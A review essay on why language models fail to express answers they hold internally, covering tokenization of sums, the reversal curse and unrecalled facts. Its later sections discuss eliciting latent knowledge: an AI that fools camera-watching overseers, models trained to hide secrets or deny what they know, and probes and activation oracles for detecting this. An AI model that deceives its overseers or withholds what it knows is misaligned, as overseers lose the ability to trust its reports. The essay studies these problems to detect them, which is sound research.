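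The method can overestimate or underestimate how often a model reaches a correct answer in an earlier layer but fails to output it. It can overestimate because an earlier layer counts as correct if any of its words, in any of 35 languages, matches the list, while the final answer has to match in one language. A correct Marathi word that Google Translate did not supply also counts as a failed translation. The method can underestimate because the lens misses many intermediate words of several tokens. To read the second token, Bafna and colleagues first append the model's actual first token, so a layer that favours a long French word has to continue from the start of a Marathi one. This procedure also favours languages whose words are often single tokens, such as English.

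More importantly, to translate the Spanish "gato" into Marathi, the model has to both identify the concept of a cat and know the Marathi word for it. The lens shows that the model has identified the concept, but it may never have learned the word, as can happen with any fact that is rare in the training data. That would be missing knowledge rather than a readout failure. Asking the model to pick the right Marathi word from a list would help distinguish the two.

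On four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B found the right concept about as often as the 8B model but produced the right word more often. This is consistent with the smaller model lacking vocabulary, but the larger model could also be better at expressing the words it knows. The share of errors attributed to translation was lower for the larger model but still high.

The two steps aren't fully separate. When Aya translated from Spanish, the right concept appeared up to 33 points more often if the target language was English than if it was Amharic. The tests covered only single words, and longer texts may work differently.

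### Sums written digit by digit

The vocabulary also affects how much of an answer the model computes before it starts to write. Some models write 578 as one token and others as three. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that this changes the task, because a model that writes one digit at a time needs only the first digit to make its first prediction.

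Researchers trained small four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers and varied the input and output formats independently. Digits came in reverse order, with the units first, so each digit could be computed without looking ahead. They then trained linear probes at the equals sign to read all three digits of the sum.

In models that wrote the sum digit by digit, the probes could read the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed close to chance at every layer. In models that wrote the sum as one token, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. This pattern held regardless of input format. The models that wrote single digits were not worse at addition, and the best of those that also read single digits got every test sum right. So a probe's failure to find the whole answer at the end of the prompt is not evidence that the model will get it wrong.

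The input format affected accuracy. Among the best models that wrote the sum as one token, those that read the numbers digit by digit were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those that read each number as one token. These figures don't support well Baeumel and colleagues' description of performance as largely independent of the input format.

Models can look ahead when the task requires it. In the usual order, the hundreds digit comes first and may depend on a carry from the tens. With this order, a probe could partly read the second digit before the model wrote anything. Its accuracy was 29% when the input was also split into digits and 69% when it was not (chance is about 10%). Accuracy for the third digit was lower, at 13% and 56%. The model presumably computes as much about the later digits as it needs for the carry.

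These were tiny models trained on one task, and a failed linear probe does not prove that information is absent. But if larger models work similarly, a wrong tens digit from a model that writes numbers one digit at a time may not mean that the model failed to express a correct answer, because it may not have computed that digit until it had written the one before it.

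## Facts that can be recalled in one direction only

A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot produce the name A when asked about B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Such a model can often pick A out of a list. Once it sees A, it can look up the fact in the order in which it learned it, so picking the right name doesn't show that it already had the reverse answer, although some researchers conclude that it did.

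### Invented people and celebrities' parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people. For 30 people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings. The training data also described a third group of people in both orders, so the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 answered new questions about the first two groups correctly.

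| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When prompted with the description of someone from the name-first group, the models assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training data. This held in all 12 runs, across four sizes of GPT-3.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79% of these questions correctly, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child in each pair, it was right only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. The 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%, because the pairs include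 only parents that GPT-4 had already named.

GPT-4 may also have refused to give some answers, since OpenAI trained it to protect people's privacy. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry. The celebrity test is still weaker evidence than the test with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which the facts appeared in GPT-4's training data.

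The reversal curse affects only what a model learned in training. If the prompt itself contains "A is B", models can easily answer the reverse question.

### Why next-token training does not teach the reverse

Training on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the probability of "Bob" after "Alice's husband is". It doesn't train the model to predict "Alice" after "Bob", because "Bob" comes last. Berglund and colleagues suggested that the training update is "myopic" because it may add information about Bob to the model's representation of Alice, but nothing makes it add information about Alice to the representation of Bob.

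Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer. Its prompt consists of a name and a relation, and attention gives them equal weight. Up to a constant factor, the logits are

logits = W z_name + W z_relation

Each name's vector z has a 1 in that name's position and zeros elsewhere, so W z_name is that name's column of W. The vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband".

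Suppose the training data contain two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dave, and always name the wife first. Solving Ma and colleagues' equations for this case gives the proportions that the weights approach over long training. The table shows these proportions multiplied by 12 so that every entry is a whole number.

| Output | Input "Alice" | Input "Carol" | Input "Bob" | Input "Dave" | Input "husband" |
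|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dave | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For "Alice's husband", adding the columns for "Alice" and "husband" gives Bob 9 and everyone else −3. For "Bob's wife", subtracting the "husband" column from the "Bob" column gives Alice and Carol 2 each and the two men −2 each. The model has learned that the answer is one of the wives, but not which one.

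The tie occurs because the block of weights that should lead from the husbands to their wives contains only zeros. "Bob" never appears as an input during training, so no example moves the weights in the column for "Bob" away from zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the tie occurs with two or more couples, provided their equations have a single solution. With one couple, there is no wrong wife to confuse with the right one. The result matches the finding that GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

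The researchers then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences change what the model learns, even though they don't say who is married to whom. The example below uses one fact to show why. Each entry measures how much more weight the model gives to the right pairing than to wrong ones.

| Output | Input "Alice" | Input "Bob" |
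|---|---|---|
| Alice | f | g |
| Bob | 1 | m |

The entry 1 represents the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and g represents the reverse fact. In this model, training favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the training data. With only the forward fact to fit, f and m can be 0. The norm is then 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g = 0. Adding the identity sentences forces f and m up to 1. The norm is then 2.24 if g = 0 but 2 if g = 1, so the matrix with the smallest norm now includes the reverse fact.

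The method worked only partly in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 random pairings of names, and accuracy on the reverse questions rose from about 0% to about 50%. The plain identity sentences had no such effect. The improvement required sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and accuracy was highest when each forward fact appeared six times. Such a sentence comes close to supplying the reversed fact, because it trains the model to output "Alice" after a phrase that refers to Bob, though the researchers describe the method as training without reversed facts.

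### What it takes to learn both directions

A different training objective can also supply an example of a fact in the missing order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. They argue that more ordinary data won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, and a rare fact may occur in only one order.

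*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares what two such training methods change inside a model. In masked language modelling, some words in a sentence are hidden, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The other method keeps next-token prediction but puts a partly hidden copy of the sentence before the full one. For example, the model might read "(hidden) > B" and then "A > B", so it has to predict A after seeing B.

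Most facts in the training data appeared in both orders, and the test used facts that the models had seen only forwards. Models with ordinary next-token training scored close to 0%. The last column gives the results when the researchers never hid A, the source entity.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Next-token prediction with a hidden copy | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
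| Synthetic relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented people | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

With these methods, a model learns to recall A from B only if training sometimes requires it to work out A, and seeing the sentence in both directions at once is not enough.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also argue that the successful models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. They found that the MLP activations from which a model predicts B are far from those from which it predicts A. Given the difference between two sets of activations, a linear classifier also could not reliably tell whether they came from a fact and its own reverse or from two unrelated facts. This is weaker evidence than the hiding experiment. The activations for A and B are used to predict different words, so they would probably differ even if both drew on a single stored fact. The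 researchers also acknowledge that a non-linear link between them could exist.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to binding, which means connecting pieces of information about the same thing. When they gave every entity its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens, ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one order. The models' mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, was between 0.81 and 0.98. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers replaced the vectors with two-token names.

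Wang and Sun propose two reasons for the drop. One is that a model represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write it, and nothing in training ties the two representations together. The other is that similar names interfere with each other. Suppose that two entities a and b activate the units of an MLP with strengths α and β, and that training would ideally move their representations along −g_a and −g_b. A training step of size η on both actually changes a by

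Δa = −η (‖α‖² g_a + (α · β) g_b)

If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α · β is 1, so a moves half as strongly in the direction meant for b as in its own.

To test the first explanation, they trained a model to predict the next entity's internal representation instead of its name. It learned to reverse facts, but it did worse when more entities shared parts of their names, as the second explanation predicts. Ma and colleagues' results also fit the second explanation, because with the identity bridge, Llama reached nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long.

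Wang and Sun's models with separate vectors never had to predict A from B for any of the test facts during training, yet they learned to do it, so the hiding experiment can't show that an explicit example of the reverse is always necessary. This result doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' theorem, in which Bob is never an input. In Wang and Sun's data, each entity took part in several relations and could be the input in one fact and the answer in another.

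Attention that runs both ways does not fully solve the problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which models that fill in hidden words in any order still fail on some reversals. It distinguishes between an answer the architecture could give and one a particular question can elicit.

### Facts that models encode but do not recall

The experiments on invented facts show that a model can hold a fact yet fail to answer a question about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured how common this is for real facts. They used only the models' answers, not their hidden states, so they could test closed models such as GPT-5.

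The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text that precedes Paterson's name and asked it to continue. In a second task, they added a direct question to the end of the same text. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task without writing out any reasoning.

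A fact counts as known only if it passes a stricter test, in which the model must answer four questions without the Wikipedia text, each correctly more than half the time. Two are direct questions, which ask for the entity that comes later in the text (who was the bassist?), and two are reverse questions, which ask for the earlier one (which band did Paterson form?).

The study covered 13 models, each of which answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. The table shows the share of all facts in each group for six of the models.

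| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34%. The paper's introduction gives a range of 25% to 33%. In the Gemma family, larger models encoded many more facts, and the share of facts they encoded but could not recall also grew.

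Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would count as having encoded 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. Success on different questions about the same fact is surely correlated, so the real effect is smaller. The Wikipedia passages, which average 116 words, could also help a model guess an answer it had not memorised, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts.

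The definitions can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it missed about 17% even when the reverse questions didn't count. The gap is also much wider for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a strong model never learned the fact.

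Thinking let models trained to reason recall 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, and it helped most where recall was worst. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall by 20.1 points on the rare facts and 11.3 points on the popular ones, narrowing the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5.

Calderon and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better retrieval. The models trained to reason became more consistent, getting nearly all eight answers right on more questions, whereas more varied answers would have made them less consistent. Inference from other facts seems unlikely to explain most of the gain because the questions need only one fact. Thinking also recovered far fewer of the facts that the models had not encoded, which fits the retrieval explanation, although such facts are probably also harder to guess or infer.

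Prompting for step-by-step reasoning had a different effect on the Gemma models, which had no special training in reasoning. They became more likely to give at least one correct answer but less likely to answer correctly consistently. Writing more text before the answer is apparently not enough by itself to make a model consistently correct.

### Does recognition show that the model had the reverse answer?

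Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. This gap is far smaller than the one for invented people, probably because the training data of such models include many facts in both orders.

When Calderon and colleagues then offered four possible answers to each question, the models no longer did worse on reverse questions. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers infer that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall the answer.

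In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) show why this inference is unsafe. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on descriptions of people invented by Berglund and colleagues. They then gave the models a description and asked for the name, either as an open question or with four names to choose from, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Scores on the open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response.

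| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The models recognised the right name on the list only when they had learned to go from the name to the description. If they had stored a link that works both ways, they should have recognised it whichever order they had learned. A model that has learned to go from name to description can recall the description of each person on the list and compare it with the one in the question, so it never has to go from the description to the name.

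Models trained on sentences that put the description before the name could name the right person unaided, but they did little better than guessing when the same name was one of four options. They seem to have started from the names in the list, and they had never learned to recall a description from a name.

Lin and colleagues checked this by asking four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before answering. When the question gave a description, the fact they wrote began with a name 70% to 97% of the time. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and chose him. Measurements of attention also showed that names affected the answer more than descriptions did in the middle and later layers. Training on the description-first facts for 20 passes instead of three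 did not help, and training on multiple-choice questions helped only with the people in those questions.

Lin and colleagues' results support the conclusion that the models had the forward fact and could compare its content with the question, which is enough to pass the test. Lin and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that the models understand that A and B are the same and are only bad at recalling backwards.

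The same applies to the Wikipedia facts. When "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can recall that the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson and see that this matches the question. The multiple-choice result therefore shows that the model knows something about the connection between Paterson and the band, but not that the question alone would have led to the band's name anywhere inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues' evidence for hidden knowledge has the same problem, since their probe also judged candidate answers already in the prompt.

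Thinking may work in a similar way, since a model can write its own list of possible bands and check each one against what it knows about that band. With thinking, GPT-5's recall rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues did not test whether the models generated and checked candidates, but open models' written reasoning could show how often they do.

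A better test would train a model on invented facts in only one order, then examine its hidden state at the end of the reverse question, before any name appears. If a probe trained on other people could rank the right name above the names of other people from the same training set, the model would have had the answer and failed to express it. The probabilities Berglund and colleagues measured make this result unlikely, but a probe can detect information that doesn't show up in the logits. If the probe did no better than chance, the fact would be in the model's weights but not in its hidden state. In that case, changing the output head would not help, but supplying the right name or getting the model to propose it still could.

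## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it knows, including where people cannot check the report. If some wrong answers occur only because the model fails to output a correct answer it holds internally, ELK looks easier, because small repairs have already recovered correct counts and verdicts from hidden states. But researchers fitted those repairs using known answers, which are unavailable in the cases where ELK matters most.

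### The diamond and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem using the example of an AI system that controls a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera recording and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people.

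Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same as if the diamond were safe. A predictor that correctly predicts the video after a swap must somehow represent the swap, because the fake is why the camera still shows a diamond.

The researchers want to add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, and then the simulator reports that the diamond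 is safe.

Labelling errors favour the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect translator agrees with 99.5% of the labels and a perfect simulator agrees with all of them.

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to favour the translator over the human simulator, and for a counterexample to each. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator has to search all those points for a diamond. A larger predictor then gives the translator more work but not the simulator, so the penalty can end up favouring the simulator. Another idea is to have a person plan the deceptions and supply the labels, but this covers only deceptions that people can invent. A later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*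 compares two worlds with identical camera footage, one of which has lost its diamond. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

These counterexamples are deliberate worst cases. They show how a method could fail, but not how likely the failure is in a real model.

The 2021 report also sets three conditions for saying that a model knows better than its answer suggests: the model has to understand the question, its answer has to be clearly wrong, and it has to know that the answer is wrong. The best evidence for the last condition is a model that correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. Most hidden answers in the probing literature have not met this standard. For example, a probe can read the number of cats in a passage from Qwen3-8B's activations,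 but that alone does not show that the model uses the number.

### Inability and withholding

A model may leave a correct answer out of its text because it cannot express the answer, or because training has taught it to say something else. The second cause doesn't require an intention to deceive. For example, a model trained to imitate human writing can learn to repeat common misconceptions.

Researchers have also trained models to withhold answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used several of these models, trained by another group, in *Activation Oracles*. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word but never say it. Others adapt their answers to the user's gender and deny knowing it when asked.

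The table compares what each cause would lead us to expect.

| Observation | The model cannot express the answer | Training taught it another answer |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the answer but the output is wrong | Expected | Expected |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers repairs the output | Expected | Expected |
| The wrong answers follow a simple rule | Possible | Expected |
| The model acts on the fact while denying it | Possible | Expected if it has a use for the fact |
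| The right answer appears when only a name or role in the prompt changes | Unlikely | Expected if training tied the wrong answer to that role |
| A copy saved before the suspect training answers correctly | Unlikely, unless training caused damage | Expected |

The first two observations make up most of the evidence for hidden answers, but they cannot distinguish between the causes. Errors that follow a rule cannot do so either, because a model that always names the second of two numbers may be copying a pattern from its prompt.

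Changing the role is more informative, provided that the format stays the same. Format alone can affect the answer: Llama-3.2-3B counts ten apples correctly when commas separate the words but incorrectly when spaces do, presumably without having been trained to hide the count.

For the secret-keeping models, the best text-only method was to start a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and let the model finish it. A correct completion shows that the model can produce the word. If the completion is wrong, the model may be unable to produce the word or may have been trained to suppress it, since thorough training could suppress a word in every context that researchers try.

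Comparing a model with copies saved earlier in training can rule out a particular stage as the source of an error, as Villuri and colleagues did when they traced Qwen3-0.6B's bias towards YES back to the base model. But this requires a copy saved before that stage, and the base model would also have any misconception learned from ordinary text.

### Finding truth without labels

If a probe could find the truth without labels, it would not need people to judge the hard cases. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this by using a fact about logic, which is that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

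1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the hidden state for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe cannot simply read the last word.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, choosing the weights that minimise the average of

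loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because without it the probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to every statement. If the probe gives the cat statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

The method answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". A probe that gave p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.9 would have the same loss of 0.05 but answer "No". CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, which requires a little information about the right answers.

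Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side. Moving the threshold, which doesn't use hidden states, therefore achieved about half of CCS's improvement over the raw answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

The test closest to ELK put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This lowered the threshold-corrected accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging, but it comes essentially from one model, because the wrong answers did not mislead most of the others.

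Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can also minimise the loss by following any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose someone adds "Banana" or "Shed" to each question at random. The table compares a probe that follows the truth with one that follows the added word.

| Question | Added word | p⁺ and p⁻ from a truth probe | p⁺ and p⁻ from a word probe |
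|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Banana | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | Banana | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Shed | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero on every row. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express the second pattern or that training would find it. A linear probe that responded only to "Banana" would give both statements in a pair the same probability, which the loss penalises. To express the second pattern, a linear probe has to respond to the combination of the added word and the "Yes" or "No".

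Hidden states do contain such combinations. Farquhar and colleagues added the two words to prompts about movie reviews for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of its runs, which differed only in their starting weights, predicted the added word perfectly.

A more realistic test added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies, although they did well on other topics.

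A probe that reports Alice's opinion is worryingly similar to the human simulator. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the test with explicit opinions, the probe may only detect whether the label repeats the word in Alice's sentence.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, but that the next most prominent difference may not be truth. The paper proposes normalising clusters of similar states separately, which could remove more distractions like "Banana". This method is less likely to remove a character's beliefs, because a consistent character's beliefs obey the same logic as the truth.

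### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Another approach uses labels only for questions that people can answer reliably. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, when an addition prompt contained "Bob", a model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it would call 123 + 456 = 679 true and 123 + 456 = 579 false.

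The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor at 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap. Like CCS, it read the hidden states for both possible answers to a question, but it learned from labels.

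Nearly all of the information about the correct answers was still present in Bob's prompts. A probe trained on correct answers in those prompts reached an AUC of about 0.86, so most of the remaining shortfall came from training probes on easy questions in a different context. Probes on middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked Bob's false answers.

The average combines very different results across tasks. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on sentiment but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions.

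CCS recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it on all the questions. This removes much of its appeal, because the point of doing without labels was to learn from the hard questions too.

Mallen and colleagues could also detect untrustworthy answers without knowing the correct ones. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs on a new question were by comparison. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95.

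These are good results, but quirky models are a favourable test. Each model had learned to answer correctly in Alice's prompts, so researchers could train their probes in a truthful context. A model that gave the same convincing falsehood to everyone would provide no such context, except on questions easy enough for people to check. Bob's rules are also much simpler than a model of what a person would believe.

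### Turning hidden states into sentences

A probe tests for one thing, which someone has to choose in advance. Other tools use a language model to describe hidden states in words. Patchscopes (2024) inserts a hidden state from one prompt into another and lets the model continue, with no extra training. LatentQA (2024) trains a model to answer questions about the inserted states. Karvonen and colleagues built on both, using a wider range of training tasks, and called the result an activation oracle.

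The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question in plain English. After the second layer, the researchers add a recorded state v to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer the vector came from. Training used about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications and guesses at the text before or after the recorded states. Guessing the text requires no human labels.

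On the Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used hidden states. Oracles did worse with facts about invented people. When three open models had learned facts such as a person's favourite food, the oracles recovered about 14% of them from states recorded while the model read the person's name. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these facts, so asking them worked far better than reading their states.

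Oracles also often state wrong guesses as if they were certain, because their training did not teach them to express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to check and that they confidently invent details when pressed. Many apparent successes come from what the paper calls text inversion, where the oracle reconstructs the text near the recorded state and answers from that. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator because it reports what a reader of the text would conclude.

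Some of the poor results arise because the reading tool has a biased threshold of its own. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (flattering the user or deferring to them), the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues reduced text inversion by training the oracle on questions about what a model would write later in its reasoning, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the earlier text alone. With other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. To filter out guesses, they also asked the same question ten times. On the Taboo task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without a filter. Accepting only answers on which at least 80% of the samples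 agreed left 19.4% of the cases, of which 94.3% were right. The accepted answers are therefore reliable, but they reveal the secret in only about 18% of all cases. Errors that the oracle makes every time also pass the filter.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced questions and answers with a test of reconstruction. One copy of the model writes a description of a hidden state h, and a second copy, cut off at the layer that h comes from, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate copy ĥ:

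share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (variance of h)

The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance. In one useful case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

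The descriptions also contain false details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty. People can check these details against the text, but they can't check a claim about an unspoken belief that way. When descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test, the researchers could only check that such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when the tests were made more realistic. That supports the method, although the descriptions might reflect the features that make a test look artificial rather than suspicion.

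Reconstruction can also miss the kind of answer that ELK is meant to find. If an answer accounts for 1% of the variance in the hidden states, a description could leave it out and still explain 99%. Current descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

### Reading computation behind meaningless tokens

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) decoded intermediate results from two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without using labels or training a reader. Both models answer some questions better when meaningless filler separates the question from the answer. A row of dots, for example, raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

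The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position to find out what the models compute at the dots. They subtracted the average scores over many examples, combined the results across positions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. This recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. Without the second model, the values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases.

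The models use what they compute at the filler positions. The researchers took what attention had stored at those positions in one run and copied it into a run with a different fact to recall. The first run's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking. The model printed that answer only 13% of the time, so other positions must matter too.

The method can also show that a model never computed the correct answer. One type of question requires the model to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). When DeepSeek V3 got these wrong, both numbers still tended to appear at the filler positions, but the sum did not. The model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them, so fixing the output head would not have helped.

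Like any use of the logit lens, this works only for values in a form that the output head can read.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

Descriptions in ordinary language work only if the language has words for what the model has computed. In 2025, John Hewitt and colleagues explored adding new words. They gave the model a new token and trained only its input vector, using examples of the concept it should stand for. People can then use the new word in prompts and ask the model to explain it in ordinary language. To check the explanation, the researchers put it into a prompt and tested whether it had the same effect as the new word.

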